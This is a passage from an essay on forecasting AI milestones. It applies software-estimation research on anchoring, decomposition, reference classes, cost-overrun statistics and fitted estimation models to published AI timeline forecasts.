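Multiplying can give an answer that is too pessimistic even when the estimate for each step is right. The developer in the earlier example had three tasks, each with an even chance of taking no more than 10 days. Multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that all three are on time, but the project has about a 40% chance of finishing within 30 days, because a quick task can make up for a slow one. Forecasters make the same mistake with AI if they give each advance its own deadline and multiply the chances of meeting them.

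Multiplying probabilities and adding durations tend to produce opposite errors. A product is too low if it includes an unnecessary step, or if the steps share a favourable cause and the forecaster doesn't raise the probabilities of later steps to reflect earlier successes. A low probability of reaching AGI by 2043 amounts to a late forecast. A sum of durations is more likely to give a date that is too early, because forecasters forget parts and add medians.

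Sums and products can each err in either direction, since a sum can include unnecessary work and a product can omit a real obstacle. Decomposition therefore doesn't always bias forecasts the same way, and a standard correction, such as always adding a year, would make some of them worse. To correct a forecast, a critic has to check whether its list of parts is too short or too long, how the forecasters combined the numbers, and what they assumed the parts have in common.

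## Anchors and the wording of the question

A forecaster can list the right parts, combine them correctly and still be misled by an anchor, a number that came up beforehand. People's estimates tend to move towards an anchor even when it has nothing to do with the question. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, describe the most famous demonstration. People spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

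Psychologists disagree about why anchors affect estimates. People may treat the number as a hint, start from it and adjust too little, or be reminded by it of similar cases. If the number works only as a hint, people will ignore it when it comes from someone who plainly knows nothing. Software researchers have tested this prediction.

### Guesses from people who know nothing

Jørgensen (2008), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, reports an experiment with software professionals at an estimation seminar, apparently the same one he published with Sjøberg in 2004. One group read that the customer thought 50 work-hours was reasonable, another read 1,000, and a third read nothing about the customer's view. The two groups given a figure also read that the customer knew very little about the effort involved and that they must not let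 the customer's expectation affect their estimates.

Aranda ran a similar experiment for a master's thesis and published it with Easterbrook in 2005. Twenty-three people, mostly graduate students in computer science, estimated how long it would take to build a system for analysing foreign trade statistics. The documents they worked from quoted a manager who admitted having no experience with software projects. The manager guessed 2 months in one version, guessed 20 months in another, and gave no number in the third.

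Løhre, a social psychologist who studied numerical anchors with Jørgensen, gave developers the anchor as part of a question. According to Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time*, 381 professional developers took part in these experiments. Løhre asked some whether a web-based library system would take less than 10 hours, and others whether a map application would take less than 1,000 hours. The control groups got no number.

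Each cell below gives the anchor and then the typical estimate that followed it.

| Task | Low anchor | No anchor | High anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's expectation (hours) | 50 → 99 | 456 | 1,000 → 555 |
| Manager's guess (months) | 2 → 6.8 | 8.3 | 20 → 17.4 |
| Library system (hours) | 10 → 30 | 60 | |
| Map application (hours) | | 40 | 1,000 → 160 |

In Jørgensen's experiment, the low anchor moved the average estimate 88% of the way from the unanchored estimate to the anchor, while the high anchor moved it 18% of the way. In Aranda's, the low anchor moved it 24% of the way, which was not a statistically significant effect, and the high anchor moved it 78%. A manager therefore can't apply a standard correction to an estimate from someone who has seen an anchor. Rejecting the anchor doesn't help much either. Nearly all the developers who considered 1,000 hours for the map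 application said it would take less, but their estimates were still four times the control group's.

Experience made little difference. In Aranda's study, the people who had estimated real projects gave averages of 7.8, 9.0 and 17.8 months, almost the same pattern as the whole sample. Their ranges shifted with the anchor too. The longest duration that the 2-month group thought likely averaged 8.7 months, less than the 12.8-month average for the shortest duration that the 20-month group thought likely. People also don't notice the effect. Most of the professionals in Jørgensen's experiment said the customer's number had not affected them at all.

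The experiments show that estimates changed, but not which ones were most accurate, because nobody built these systems for the researchers. A high anchor might improve the estimate of someone who would otherwise be too optimistic.

### Smaller effects in real work

Those exercises were short, and nobody depended on the answers. For a more realistic test, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies in twelve countries an average of about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects. The companies did not know they were part of an experiment. The researchers randomly gave some of them altered specifications.

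One alteration added a preliminary budget worth about 100 work-hours and a note that the budget was not based on any knowledge of the cost. The median estimate was 956 hours without this passage and 724 with it, which is 24% lower. In the seminar experiment, the low anchor lowered the average by 78%. Both anchors were roughly a tenth of the corresponding unanchored estimate.

Completely irrelevant details also affected the companies less than the students. Students had estimated 117 hours from a one-page specification and 173 hours from the same text spread over seven pages. When the companies received a text on three pages instead of twelve, their median estimate fell only from 330 hours to 295.

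The effect of a tight schedule hardly shrank. Some companies read that the client expected development to start on 3 February and the system to launch on 23 February. Such a rush should increase the effort, if anything, but the median estimate fell by 34%, from 214 hours to 142. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) report in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* that this was the only large and statistically significant effect of the four they tested. Jørgensen had called the budget effect significant in 2008, but the published paper does not. In a review of the paper under the same title, Aranda (2011) accepted that the laboratory effects had been larger, including the ones in the thesis.

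Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort* that companies doing real work are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant information, but that relevant information can still mislead them badly. A published date for an AI milestone is more like the client's launch date than a random number on a wheel, because it is relevant and usually comes from someone who has thought about the subject. This suggests that anchors could matter in AI forecasting even though professionals resist irrelevant ones.

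### Teaching people about anchors

Telling people to ignore the number did not work in the seminar experiment, so Shepperd and colleagues tried teaching developers about the bias. They asked 410 developers to estimate how many lines of code an hour they had written on their last project. Before estimating, half had to say whether the figure was more than 1, and the other half whether it was less than 200. By then, 118 of the developers had already attended a workshop of two to three hours on biases in judgment, including anchoring.

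Without the workshop, the developers' median answer was 10 lines an hour after the low anchor and 100 after the high one, even though they were describing work they had already done. With the workshop, the medians were 10 and 30. (This comparison leaves out three countries with unusual averages.) The paper's summary reports 0.72 as the standardised effect of the anchoring that remained, but the results section reports it as the effect of the workshop itself. The averages, trimmed of extreme values, are easier to interpret. The high-anchor group's average was 73 lines an hour above the low-anchor group's without the workshop and 21 above it with the workshop.

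This is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned developers to anchors but not to the workshop. The developers who had no workshop came from earlier experiments, in a different mix of countries. Those who attended answered the question immediately afterwards, so some may have recognised the trick they had just learned about. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Other studies of bias training have found moderate effects or none. In one, from the oil and gas industry, training reduced overconfidence but not anchoring.

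### Why listing the parts gives no protection

An anchor can shift a total even when people estimate each part separately, although a customer who suggests a total rarely suggests a number for testing or installation. Aranda notes that the people in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's 2004 experiment were told to estimate activity by activity, and the customer's expectation still changed their totals. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, students divided the work for a university course into activities, and their estimates were unrealistically low or high depending on the anchor. Someone with a total in mind can get close to it by taking a little off each part, perhaps without noticing. Adding up the parts doesn't cancel this bias, because all the parts share it.

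The estimate for one part can also anchor the estimate for the next. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, 56 professionals estimated a medium-sized task after estimating either a small or a large one. Their median estimate for the medium-sized task was 95 hours after the small task and 195 hours after the large one. People who rated themselves as more competent showed the effect too. A repeat with 17 people at another company found a difference in the same direction, with medians of 72 and 90 hours, but it was not statistically significant.

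This may help explain why Jørgensen's seven teams, which all estimated the 1,340-hour project first, mostly overestimated the 766-hour one. Grimstad and Jørgensen suggest that the larger project raised the later estimates, but warn that the data have many limitations. The *AI 2027* gap table could have a similar problem. Its first row, the time horizon, was the longest gap for both Lifland and Jurkovic. If they worked down the list and the software finding carries over, their first estimate would have raised the later ones. This is only an inference, because nobody has asked AI forecasters to estimate the same gaps in a different order.

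### A 69-year gap between two survey questions

The largest apparent effect of wording in AI forecasting comes from a survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. That gap is 69 years, compared with 104 years in the previous year's survey.

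The dates are in an odd order, with full automation of labour coming 69 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so those machines should be able to do every occupation as well, and full automation of labour should be possible at the same time or earlier. Different respondents answered the two questions, so few of them had to notice the conflict.

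Part of the gap may come from a real difference in meaning. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both groups were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it had been adopted, so this explanation works only if many respondents overlooked that instruction. Some respondents may also have felt that a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

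The two groups also differed in what they were asked first. Those who dated the full automation of labour had already given dates for particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and for one they expected to be among the last to be automated, while the other group had not been asked about occupations beforehand.

The list could have changed the answers by unpacking, since thinking about a surgeon's work may remind people of difficulties they would overlook when asked about "every task". It could also have changed them by anchoring, because the respondents had just written down several dates. The two effects are hard to tell apart here. A late date for the last occupation is also a good reason for a late final answer, because full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated. The dates for easier jobs would, if anything, have made the final answer earlier.

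The published medians can't show how much each cause contributed. A new survey could measure this by asking some people about every task after the list of occupations, and others about the full automation of labour without the list. Another group could read the occupation names without giving dates for them. If the names alone produced late answers, the cause would be unpacking rather than anchoring.

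Wording affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same, by 10 to 15 years according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, the survey asked some people for the year by which a milestone had a given chance of happening, and asked others for its chance of happening by a given date. The second question supplies a date, which could act as an anchor, but anchoring is only one possible explanation for the measured difference between the answers.

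According to Sarma and colleagues, this was still the most recent large survey of its kind in early 2026. Its answers are three years old and predate most of the progress in AI agents, so 2047 is a poor guide to what AI researchers expect today. But the 69-year gap is still good evidence that a survey's median depends heavily on how the question describes the milestone.

### Where anchors could enter a forecasting model

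Experiments have measured anchoring in software estimates, but the evidence about AI forecasting models comes mostly from what forecasters disclose about their own methods. In an August 2026 disclosure from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the model's parameters. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model predicted before he chose his uplift parameters.

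Small changes to the inputs can noticeably shift the forecast. Kokotajlo's three inputs for that model (present uplift, required uplift and doubling time) gave a wait of 21 months. Changing each input by 10% in the direction of an earlier date gives 17 months, and changing each by 10% the other way gives 26, a difference of nine months. The evidence for each input is much less precise than 10%, so nobody could object to any one of these changes.

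An absurd result can reveal an error in the inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had some reason to distrust their guesses when these implied that a superhuman researcher would speed up AI research 417-fold. But a forecaster who re-examines the inputs only when the result is surprising will tend to end up near their original opinion.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons, gave almost the same date for the automated coder, and this made him slightly more confident. (The group also calls these measures anchors, but means points for calibrating a model.) He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates, which offers some protection against anchoring. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and someone who already expects the automated coder soon may find fast growth plausible in each case without doing any arithmetic. The agreement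 would be stronger evidence if three people had each set the inputs for one method without knowing the others' answers.

Kokotajlo also used a longer doubling time than the staff surveys suggested, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. This may well have improved the estimate, but it also made the group's forecasts less independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

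Another possible anchor is the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo compares real progress with the scenario and stretches the remaining time to match. A pace of 75% puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% puts it in early 2028. The anchoring is limited, because the forecast depends on the scenario's proportions but not on its overall speed. If the whole scenario had been twice as slow, real progress would have looked twice as fast, and the method would have given the same date. But suppose a scenario puts an early milestone at 10 months and the final one at 20, and the early one actually takes 13. The method then predicts 26 months for the final one. If the scenario had put the final milestone at 30 months, the method would predict 39, and the early results could not show which scenario was right.

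Public dates may influence people who have never seen the model. Forecasters are often right to take a well-informed forecast into account, but counting it again each time someone repeats it is a mistake. Suppose five forecasters each have a private estimate with a typical error of six years, and all have read a published date with a typical error of the same size. Each reports the midpoint between the two. Their answers will typically differ from their average by about three years. An outsider who assumed the forecasts were independent would expect the average to be off by about 1.3 years. Its typical error is actually 3.3 years, because averaging doesn't reduce the error in the date they all read.

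Some evidence also suggests that forecasters don't anchor strongly on other people's dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and know each other's numbers, but Lifland wrote in August 2026 that the gap between their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had stayed about the same size. If colleagues' dates affected them as strongly as the customer's number affected the seminar participants, the gap should have narrowed. Each could still be anchored on their own earlier forecasts, which would help keep the gap open.

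### Keeping the numbers apart

Jørgensen thinks the only really effective remedy is to remove the misleading information before anyone estimates. He recommends that one person remove it from the specification and that others do the estimating. Anyone who knows what answer the client or manager wants should not help estimate. If the estimated cost is too high, the client should ask for less software instead of a lower estimate.

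AI forecasters can't forget the dates they have read, but they could apply this advice to the inputs. Someone who had never used the model could estimate the present coding uplift from the staff surveys and experiments, without knowing what date that estimate would produce. Several people could independently estimate the inputs in different orders, so that earlier estimates would be less likely to influence later ones in the same way for everyone.

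The first estimates need to be independent because later estimates rarely are. Jørgensen cites a study in which an early estimate based on little information strongly biased the re-estimation, even though the researchers had told the estimators not to use it. A group that revises its forecast every quarter faces a similar risk of bias from its earlier forecasts. Halstead chose a first set of parameters for the AI Futures Model in August 2026, but by then other people's forecasts from the model had been public for months.

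Forecasters could also record their parameters before running the model and publish any later changes with the reasons for them. This would not remove an anchor already in someone's mind, but it would show how much the results influenced the inputs. Without such a record, readers know that Lifland looked at the uplift model's results first but can't tell whether that made any difference.

Weaker remedies may still help people who have already seen a date. According to Shepperd and colleagues, experiments have reduced anchoring by asking people to consider why the anchor might be wrong, or by giving them a second, more relevant number, but neither method came close to eliminating it. A forecaster who has just read that AGI will arrive in 2028 could write down the strongest argument for 2040 before choosing a date, and one who has long expected 2050 could do the same for 2030.

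## Reference classes and the size of overruns

A plan can act as an anchor too. Someone who estimates that a job will take ten weeks and then adds a margin for delays usually stays too close to ten. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) recommended looking at how long similar jobs had taken.

### The inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish singular from distributional information. Singular information is about the case itself, such as a novel's plot and author. Distributional information is about outcomes in similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scarce and unreliable. This produces the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even though they have missed many earlier deadlines. Wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but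 people also underestimate when they are penalized for it.

The explanation is that planners work through the components of their own plan, an approach that *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the inside view. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual storms. If ten such problems each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance of at least one, but a planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss each of them. The alternative, now known as the outside view, is to skip the components and look at how long similar projects usually last.

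Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, an overrun of 64%. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for if everything went as badly as possible. Their predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer tended to do so (the correlation was 0.77).

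In a separate classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. But they didn't use this record when predicting, and they tended to blame earlier delays on temporary circumstances. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told people to connect their past experiences with the new prediction.

Listing the parts of a job is a mistake only if the forecaster ignores the record of past projects. That record isn't always usable. Among the software teams Jørgensen studied, comparison with past projects helped only those that remembered very similar ones.

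### From a class to a forecast

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a class of finished cases, finds the average and spread of their outcomes, and then decides where the present case belongs among them. Kahneman and Tversky give a rule for the last step. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, their index of accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The corrected forecast starts at the average, which is where a publisher with no skill should leave it, and moves 60% of the way to the publisher's estimate. That gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

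Kahneman and Tversky suggest predicting a development project's percentage overrun instead of its cost. Similar things make plans unrealistic in many fields, so projects from different fields can form a class even if they seem unlike each other. This is why forecasters collect overrun statistics.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes working with a team on a school curriculum. He asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had done. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team had not known these odds. A commenter on *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* says the curriculum actually took eight years.

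Planners of large public works later adopted the method. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use on a real project, a tram line in Edinburgh. Britain and Denmark have since made the method mandatory for big public projects. This official adoption makes it respectable but doesn't show that it is accurate, and Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

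### How far software projects overrun

Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* compared ten surveys from six countries. Between 60% and 80% of projects ran over budget or schedule, and the average overrun in cost or effort was probably 30% to 40%. None of the surveys used a random sample, and managers may have under-reported their overruns. The typical figure also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. For Jenkins and colleagues' survey of 72 projects, the review gives a median cost overrun of 34%, while a later paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues lists the mean as 67%. The schedule overrun in the same survey was 22%.

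The most famous figure is much higher. The *Chaos Report* (2014), a reprint of a 1994 report by the American consultancy Standish Group, said that companies would cancel 31.1% of their software projects and that another 52.7% would cost 189% of the original estimate, an overrun of 89%. Elsewhere, however, the consultancy wrote of a 189% *overrun*, and in one place it included the cancelled projects without explaining how it had measured their overruns.

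Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, recalculated the average overrun from the consultancy's breakdown and got about 89%, but this covers only the projects that had gone wrong. If the successful 16% had no overrun, the average for all completed projects would be about 68%, twice what other surveys found. The way the consultancy chose its sample may explain the remaining difference. It had asked executives "to share failure stories", and its questionnaire apparently had no way to record a project that came in under budget. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected the projects, it replied that answering would be like giving away its business for free.

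Later editions reported averages of 142%, 69%, 45% and 43%, a fall that Jørgensen and Moløkken find too fast to believe. According to InfoQ, the consultancy's founder was also concerned about the first drop, held back the 1996 survey to investigate, and attributed the drop to changes in software development. The dispute matters because an inflated benchmark makes bad estimates look good. One project report excused an overrun of 146% by citing an industry average of 189%.

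Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects, 92% of them run by public agencies, and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six was what they call a black swan, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. If these are simple averages, the black swans alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other projects must have averaged about 8% under budget.

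*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found an even more lopsided pattern in a larger sample. It collected 5,392 projects, 4,677 of which had both estimated and actual costs. The median project was on budget, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The worst overrun was on a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Of the projects, 60% stayed within budget, 29% went over but cost no more than double their estimates, and 11% cost more than double. The paper calls this last group the tail and reports its share as 26.5%, but the *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this is 495 of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

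Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits the tail of cost overruns. Among projects that more than double their budget, the share costing more than x times the estimate is about (x/2)^(−1.3). Each doubling of x therefore leaves about 41% as many projects, and one in eight of these projects should cost more than ten times the estimate. The data contain even more of these extreme cases than the power law predicts. A lognormal distribution, the usual choice for task durations, fitted the tail significantly worse.

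They suggest that the tail comes from dependencies, because an overrun in one component can spread to those that depend on it. They simulated this in 5,000 projects of 300 components each, and the totals roughly followed a power law. This is modest support, because they gave one component 75 dependents and another 25, which makes occasional very large overruns likely. But if the explanation is right, errors in connected parts don't cancel when a forecaster adds up the parts.

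Extreme overruns seem to be rarer for schedules than for budgets, which matters for AI because its forecasters predict dates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had schedule data for 962 of the projects. By their fitted curves, about a quarter of late projects take more than twice as long as planned, and a similar share of over-budget projects cost more than twice as much as planned. But only about 0.6% of late projects take more than ten times as long, while 3% of over-budget projects cost more than ten times as much.

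### Why adding the average is a poor correction

Suppose a company has ten projects, each with a budget of $1 million. Nine cost exactly that, and the tenth costs $9 million. The average overrun is 80%, as in the large study. If the company adds 80% to every budget, the total is right, but nine projects get $800,000 they don't need and the tenth is still $7.2 million short.

The average overrun is also hard to learn from experience. If one project in ten is a disaster, a manager who has seen ten projects has a 35% chance of having seen no disasters, and in that case will conclude that no correction is needed. Even with thousands of projects, the average depends on how fast the tail thins out, which is described by the exponent of the fitted curve. With the best-fitting exponent, projects that more than double their budget cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. The exponent is uncertain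 by about 0.2 either way, so that average could be anywhere from 6 to 22. In part of the tail, the exponent is so low that the fitted curve has no finite mean, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average overrun doesn't exist. Any real list of projects has an average, and overruns are limited because companies eventually stop paying, but the average of one list may be a bad guide to the next.

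A better correction starts with how much risk the planner will accept. Based on the large study, the original budget has a 60% chance of being enough, double the budget has an 89% chance, and ten times the budget has about a 99% chance. For an AI forecast, the median date may therefore need little change, while the late end of the range needs to move much later.

Some shortcuts are worse than the average. *Double Whammy* (2013), an early analysis of the black-swan data, advises expecting a project that is 20% over budget at the halfway point to end 540% over, because 20 to the power of 2.1 is about 540. This rule can't be right, because its answer depends on whether the overrun is written as 20% or 0.2, and 0.2 to the same power is about 0.03, or 3%.

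### What the records leave out

Data on overruns mostly leave out unfinished projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on terminated projects, and Buehler and colleagues had to leave out four students who still hadn't submitted a thesis two semesters later. Seymour's figures show how much this can matter. He estimated that 40% of teams never finished and the rest took seven to ten years. If those times were spread evenly, the successful teams took eight and a half years on average, but a new team wouldn't have an even chance of being done until nine and a half years had passed. AI milestones differ because if one company gives up, another can still reach the milestone.

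People can bias a forecast, deliberately or not, by choosing which class to use. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a new book belongs with others by the same author, others on the same topic, and hardcover novels in general. A narrow class is more relevant but has fewer cases, and a broad one may contain books that are nothing like the new one. The same problem arises with projects. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, cites figures showing that every Olympic Games studied went over budget, as did 97% of nuclear power projects. Someone can make the forecast for a new data centre more pessimistic by calling it heavy infrastructure, or more optimistic by calling it an IT project.

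Estimates can also be low on purpose. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may understate the cost to win political approval. In the large IT study, each organisation negotiated its budgets internally, so part of the recorded overrun reflects bargaining. Adding that part to an honest forecast would correct for a bias the forecast doesn't have. Unlike a forecaster with nothing to sell, an AI company raising money may have a similar reason to promise early results.

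### Four classes for an AI milestone

The first candidate reference class is ambitious research goals. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors method, which Epoch AI summarises in a review of timeline models, estimates the chance of success using only when AI research began, how much effort has gone into it and the fact that it hasn't yet succeeded. The method generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of success after a run of failures. If the chance in the first year was 1/m and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next k years is k/(m + n + k − 1).

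Counting from 1956, when AI became a field, gives 70 failed years by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule sets m at 2, which gives a 25% chance of success by 2050. But m = 2 also implies an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd. With m at 100 the chance by 2050 is 12%, and with m at 1,000 it is 2%. Davidson's model, which combines several such choices, gave 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

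The unit of effort matters even more than m. Suppose a trial is one seventieth of all AI research done so far, instead of a year, and the world does another ten times that total by 2050. With m still at 100, the chance rises from 12% to 81%. The model also ignores, by design, how close AI has come to the milestone. Seventy years without visible progress would give the same answer as seventy years that ended with AI systems writing most of a company's code. The model was defensible as a starting point for someone about to add other evidence, but its output is a poor final forecast.

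Past predictions of AI make up the second class. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction, from 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts, was that it was 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and these looked much like the rest. Made today, the most common prediction would point to 2042–2051.

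Armstrong and Sotala have good evidence that experts had no special skill, but the fifteen failed predictions are weaker evidence of when AI will arrive. They all failed because human-level AI did not yet exist, so they amount to one observation. Until a one-time event happens, every prediction of it that has come due will have failed, so we would see a perfect record of failure whether AI was close or far away.

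They also thought insights were much harder to predict than steady work, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. Laplace's rule, applied in 2012, would have given a proof about an 8% chance within 14 years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One proof that had an 8% chance doesn't refute the rule. But the rule was based only on the number of years without a proof, so it couldn't account for mathematicians having a new tool.

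The third class, large engineering projects, provides only a factor by which to lengthen an existing estimate. The three gaps in the illustrative list added up to 27 months, which put the automated coder in March 2029. The 22% schedule overrun in Jenkins's survey moves that to September 2029. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite a study by Little of 106 projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as planned. Doubling the 27 months gives June 2031. Little's slowest project took nearly seven times as long as planned, which would give about 2042.

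It isn't clear that any of these corrections should apply to AI forecasts. The planning fallacy concerns people's predictions about their own work, and most AI forecasters are predicting somebody else's. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long another person would take, they overestimated the time.

The fourth class is recent benchmark milestones. These are the most similar cases, but there are few of them, and some came later than forecast while others came earlier. The milestones in the early predictions of *AI 2027* came about 33% late by its makers' later estimate. The same overrun here would move the automated coder's arrival from March 2029 to December 2029. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for time horizons was too slow. At its implied growth rate, going from 5 hours to 12 should have taken nearly seven months, but it took about two. If the three gaps closed in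 a third of the expected time, the automated coder would arrive in September 2027. Benchmark results may also overstate AI's ability, since a model can do well on a test and still fall short at the job the test represents.

| Class | Rule | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious research goals | Davidson's model | Transformative AI: 11% chance by 2050, median after 2100 |
| Past predictions of AI | Usual answer, 16–25 years | Human-level AI: 2042–2051 |
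| Software projects (Jenkins) | Add 22% | Automated coder: September 2029 |
| Software projects (Little) | Double | Automated coder: June 2031 |
| Early *AI 2027* predictions | Add 33% | Automated coder: December 2029 |
| Cotra's time-horizon forecast | Divide by three | Automated coder: September 2027 |

The first two rows are for harder milestones than the automated coder, which explains some of the spread. The other four rows start from the same 27-month estimate but still differ by almost four years.

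### Is AI too unusual for the outside view?

Defenders of the outside view can give a good answer to anyone who says that no reference class fits AI, because planners always say that about their own projects. Kahneman and Lovallo found that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique. Buehler's students could explain why each earlier delay had been a special case, and they were late again. A detailed story about how AI will progress feels convincing partly because it is detailed, and Kahneman and Tversky warn that knowing a case well hides its resemblance to others. Even a rough reference class offers some protection against completely unrealistic forecasts.

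But Kahneman and Tversky accept that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record. One of their examples is the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia, which is much more like an AI milestone than a thesis or a website is. They say the expert has to rely on singular information for such problems.

I think the second position is closer to the truth for the date itself, but forecasters still can't ignore the classes altogether. If a forecaster can correctly predict which of two AI milestones will come first 75% of the time, their accuracy index is 0.5, so the publisher's correction moves their 27-month estimate halfway to the class average. The result is 30 months with Jenkins's projects as the class and about 40 with Little's. The correction halves the difference between the classes but doesn't show which one to use.

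The classes are more useful for judging how wide a forecast's range should be. Kahneman and Tversky show that, under standard assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, knowledge of the case narrows the range by only 13%. Anyone whose range for an AI milestone is much narrower than the spread of outcomes in every plausible class is claiming a very high correlation, and no forecaster of AGI has a record of outcomes to support that claim.

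## Forecasting from records of finished work

Reference classes usually come from other people's projects, but a software company can also use its own records. It can fit a formula to its finished projects, or measure how fast a team finishes small pieces of work and assume that the pace will continue. Both methods avoid estimating each part separately, but they still require knowing how much work there is, which is the hardest number to find for an AI milestone.

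### Formulas fitted to past projects

A formal estimation model turns a description of a project into a number of hours by a fixed calculation. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, separates models from expert judgment by this last step alone. If someone settles on the number by intuition, it is a judgment, however carefully they listed the activities beforehand. Many models have this form:

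Effort = a × Size^b × adjustment factor

Size might be measured in thousands of lines of code. The model's builders estimate a and b from finished projects, and the adjustment factor accounts for things like the team's skill and tools. Suppose a is 3, b is 1.1 and effort is in person-months. A 10,000-line program then takes 3 × 10^1.1, or 38 person-months, and a 20,000-line program takes 81, slightly more than twice as much. If the team is trying a development method for the first time, an adjustment factor of 1.2 raises the estimate for the smaller program from 38 person-months to 45.

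The best-known model of this kind is software engineer Barry Boehm's COCOMO. Its basic version uses little more than a project's size in lines of code, and Boehm says its estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of the 63 projects in the COCOMO database. A version that adds 15 ratings, for things like the programmers' ability, came that close for 78%. But Boehm had built the model from those same projects, so the 78% doesn't show how well it predicts new ones. In *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, Shepperd (2025) recalls that independent studies found such models performed very poorly outside the setting they came from. The number of lines is also rarely known until a project is nearly finished, so the estimator has to guess it.

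A company can avoid the first problem by fitting a regression to its own projects. It can also search them for analogies, a method that Shepperd and Schofield automated in 1997. Their program described each finished project by a set of features, measured how far it was from the new project, and based its estimate on the closest few, usually two to five. The program had the hours for each finished project on record, whereas most of Jørgensen's seven teams failed to recall how many hours a similar project had taken.

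Shepperd and Schofield tested the program on 275 projects in nine datasets by hiding each project in turn and predicting it from the others. It did at least as well as regression on every dataset. Later results were less consistent. One review, which Shepperd helped to write, counted nine papers in favour of analogy, seven in favour of regression and four undecided, while a review by other researchers counted 36 comparisons for analogy and four against. Shepperd now admits that he and Schofield wanted analogy to win and reported its best results without showing how much the accuracy varied. A more useful finding for forecasters is that accuracy began to level off at about ten past projects, but nobody has ten finished AI milestones of the relevant kind.

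### When experts beat the formulas

Jørgensen's earlier count of studies comparing experts with models had favored neither. By 2007, experts were more accurate on average in ten of the sixteen usable studies. Across the twelve studies that reported comparable errors, the average error, weighted by number of estimates, was only slightly lower for experts (99%) than for models (107%). Excluding one laboratory study with extreme errors lowers both figures to 78%. Among the six studies of real projects, experts were more accurate in three and models in three, with no large differences.

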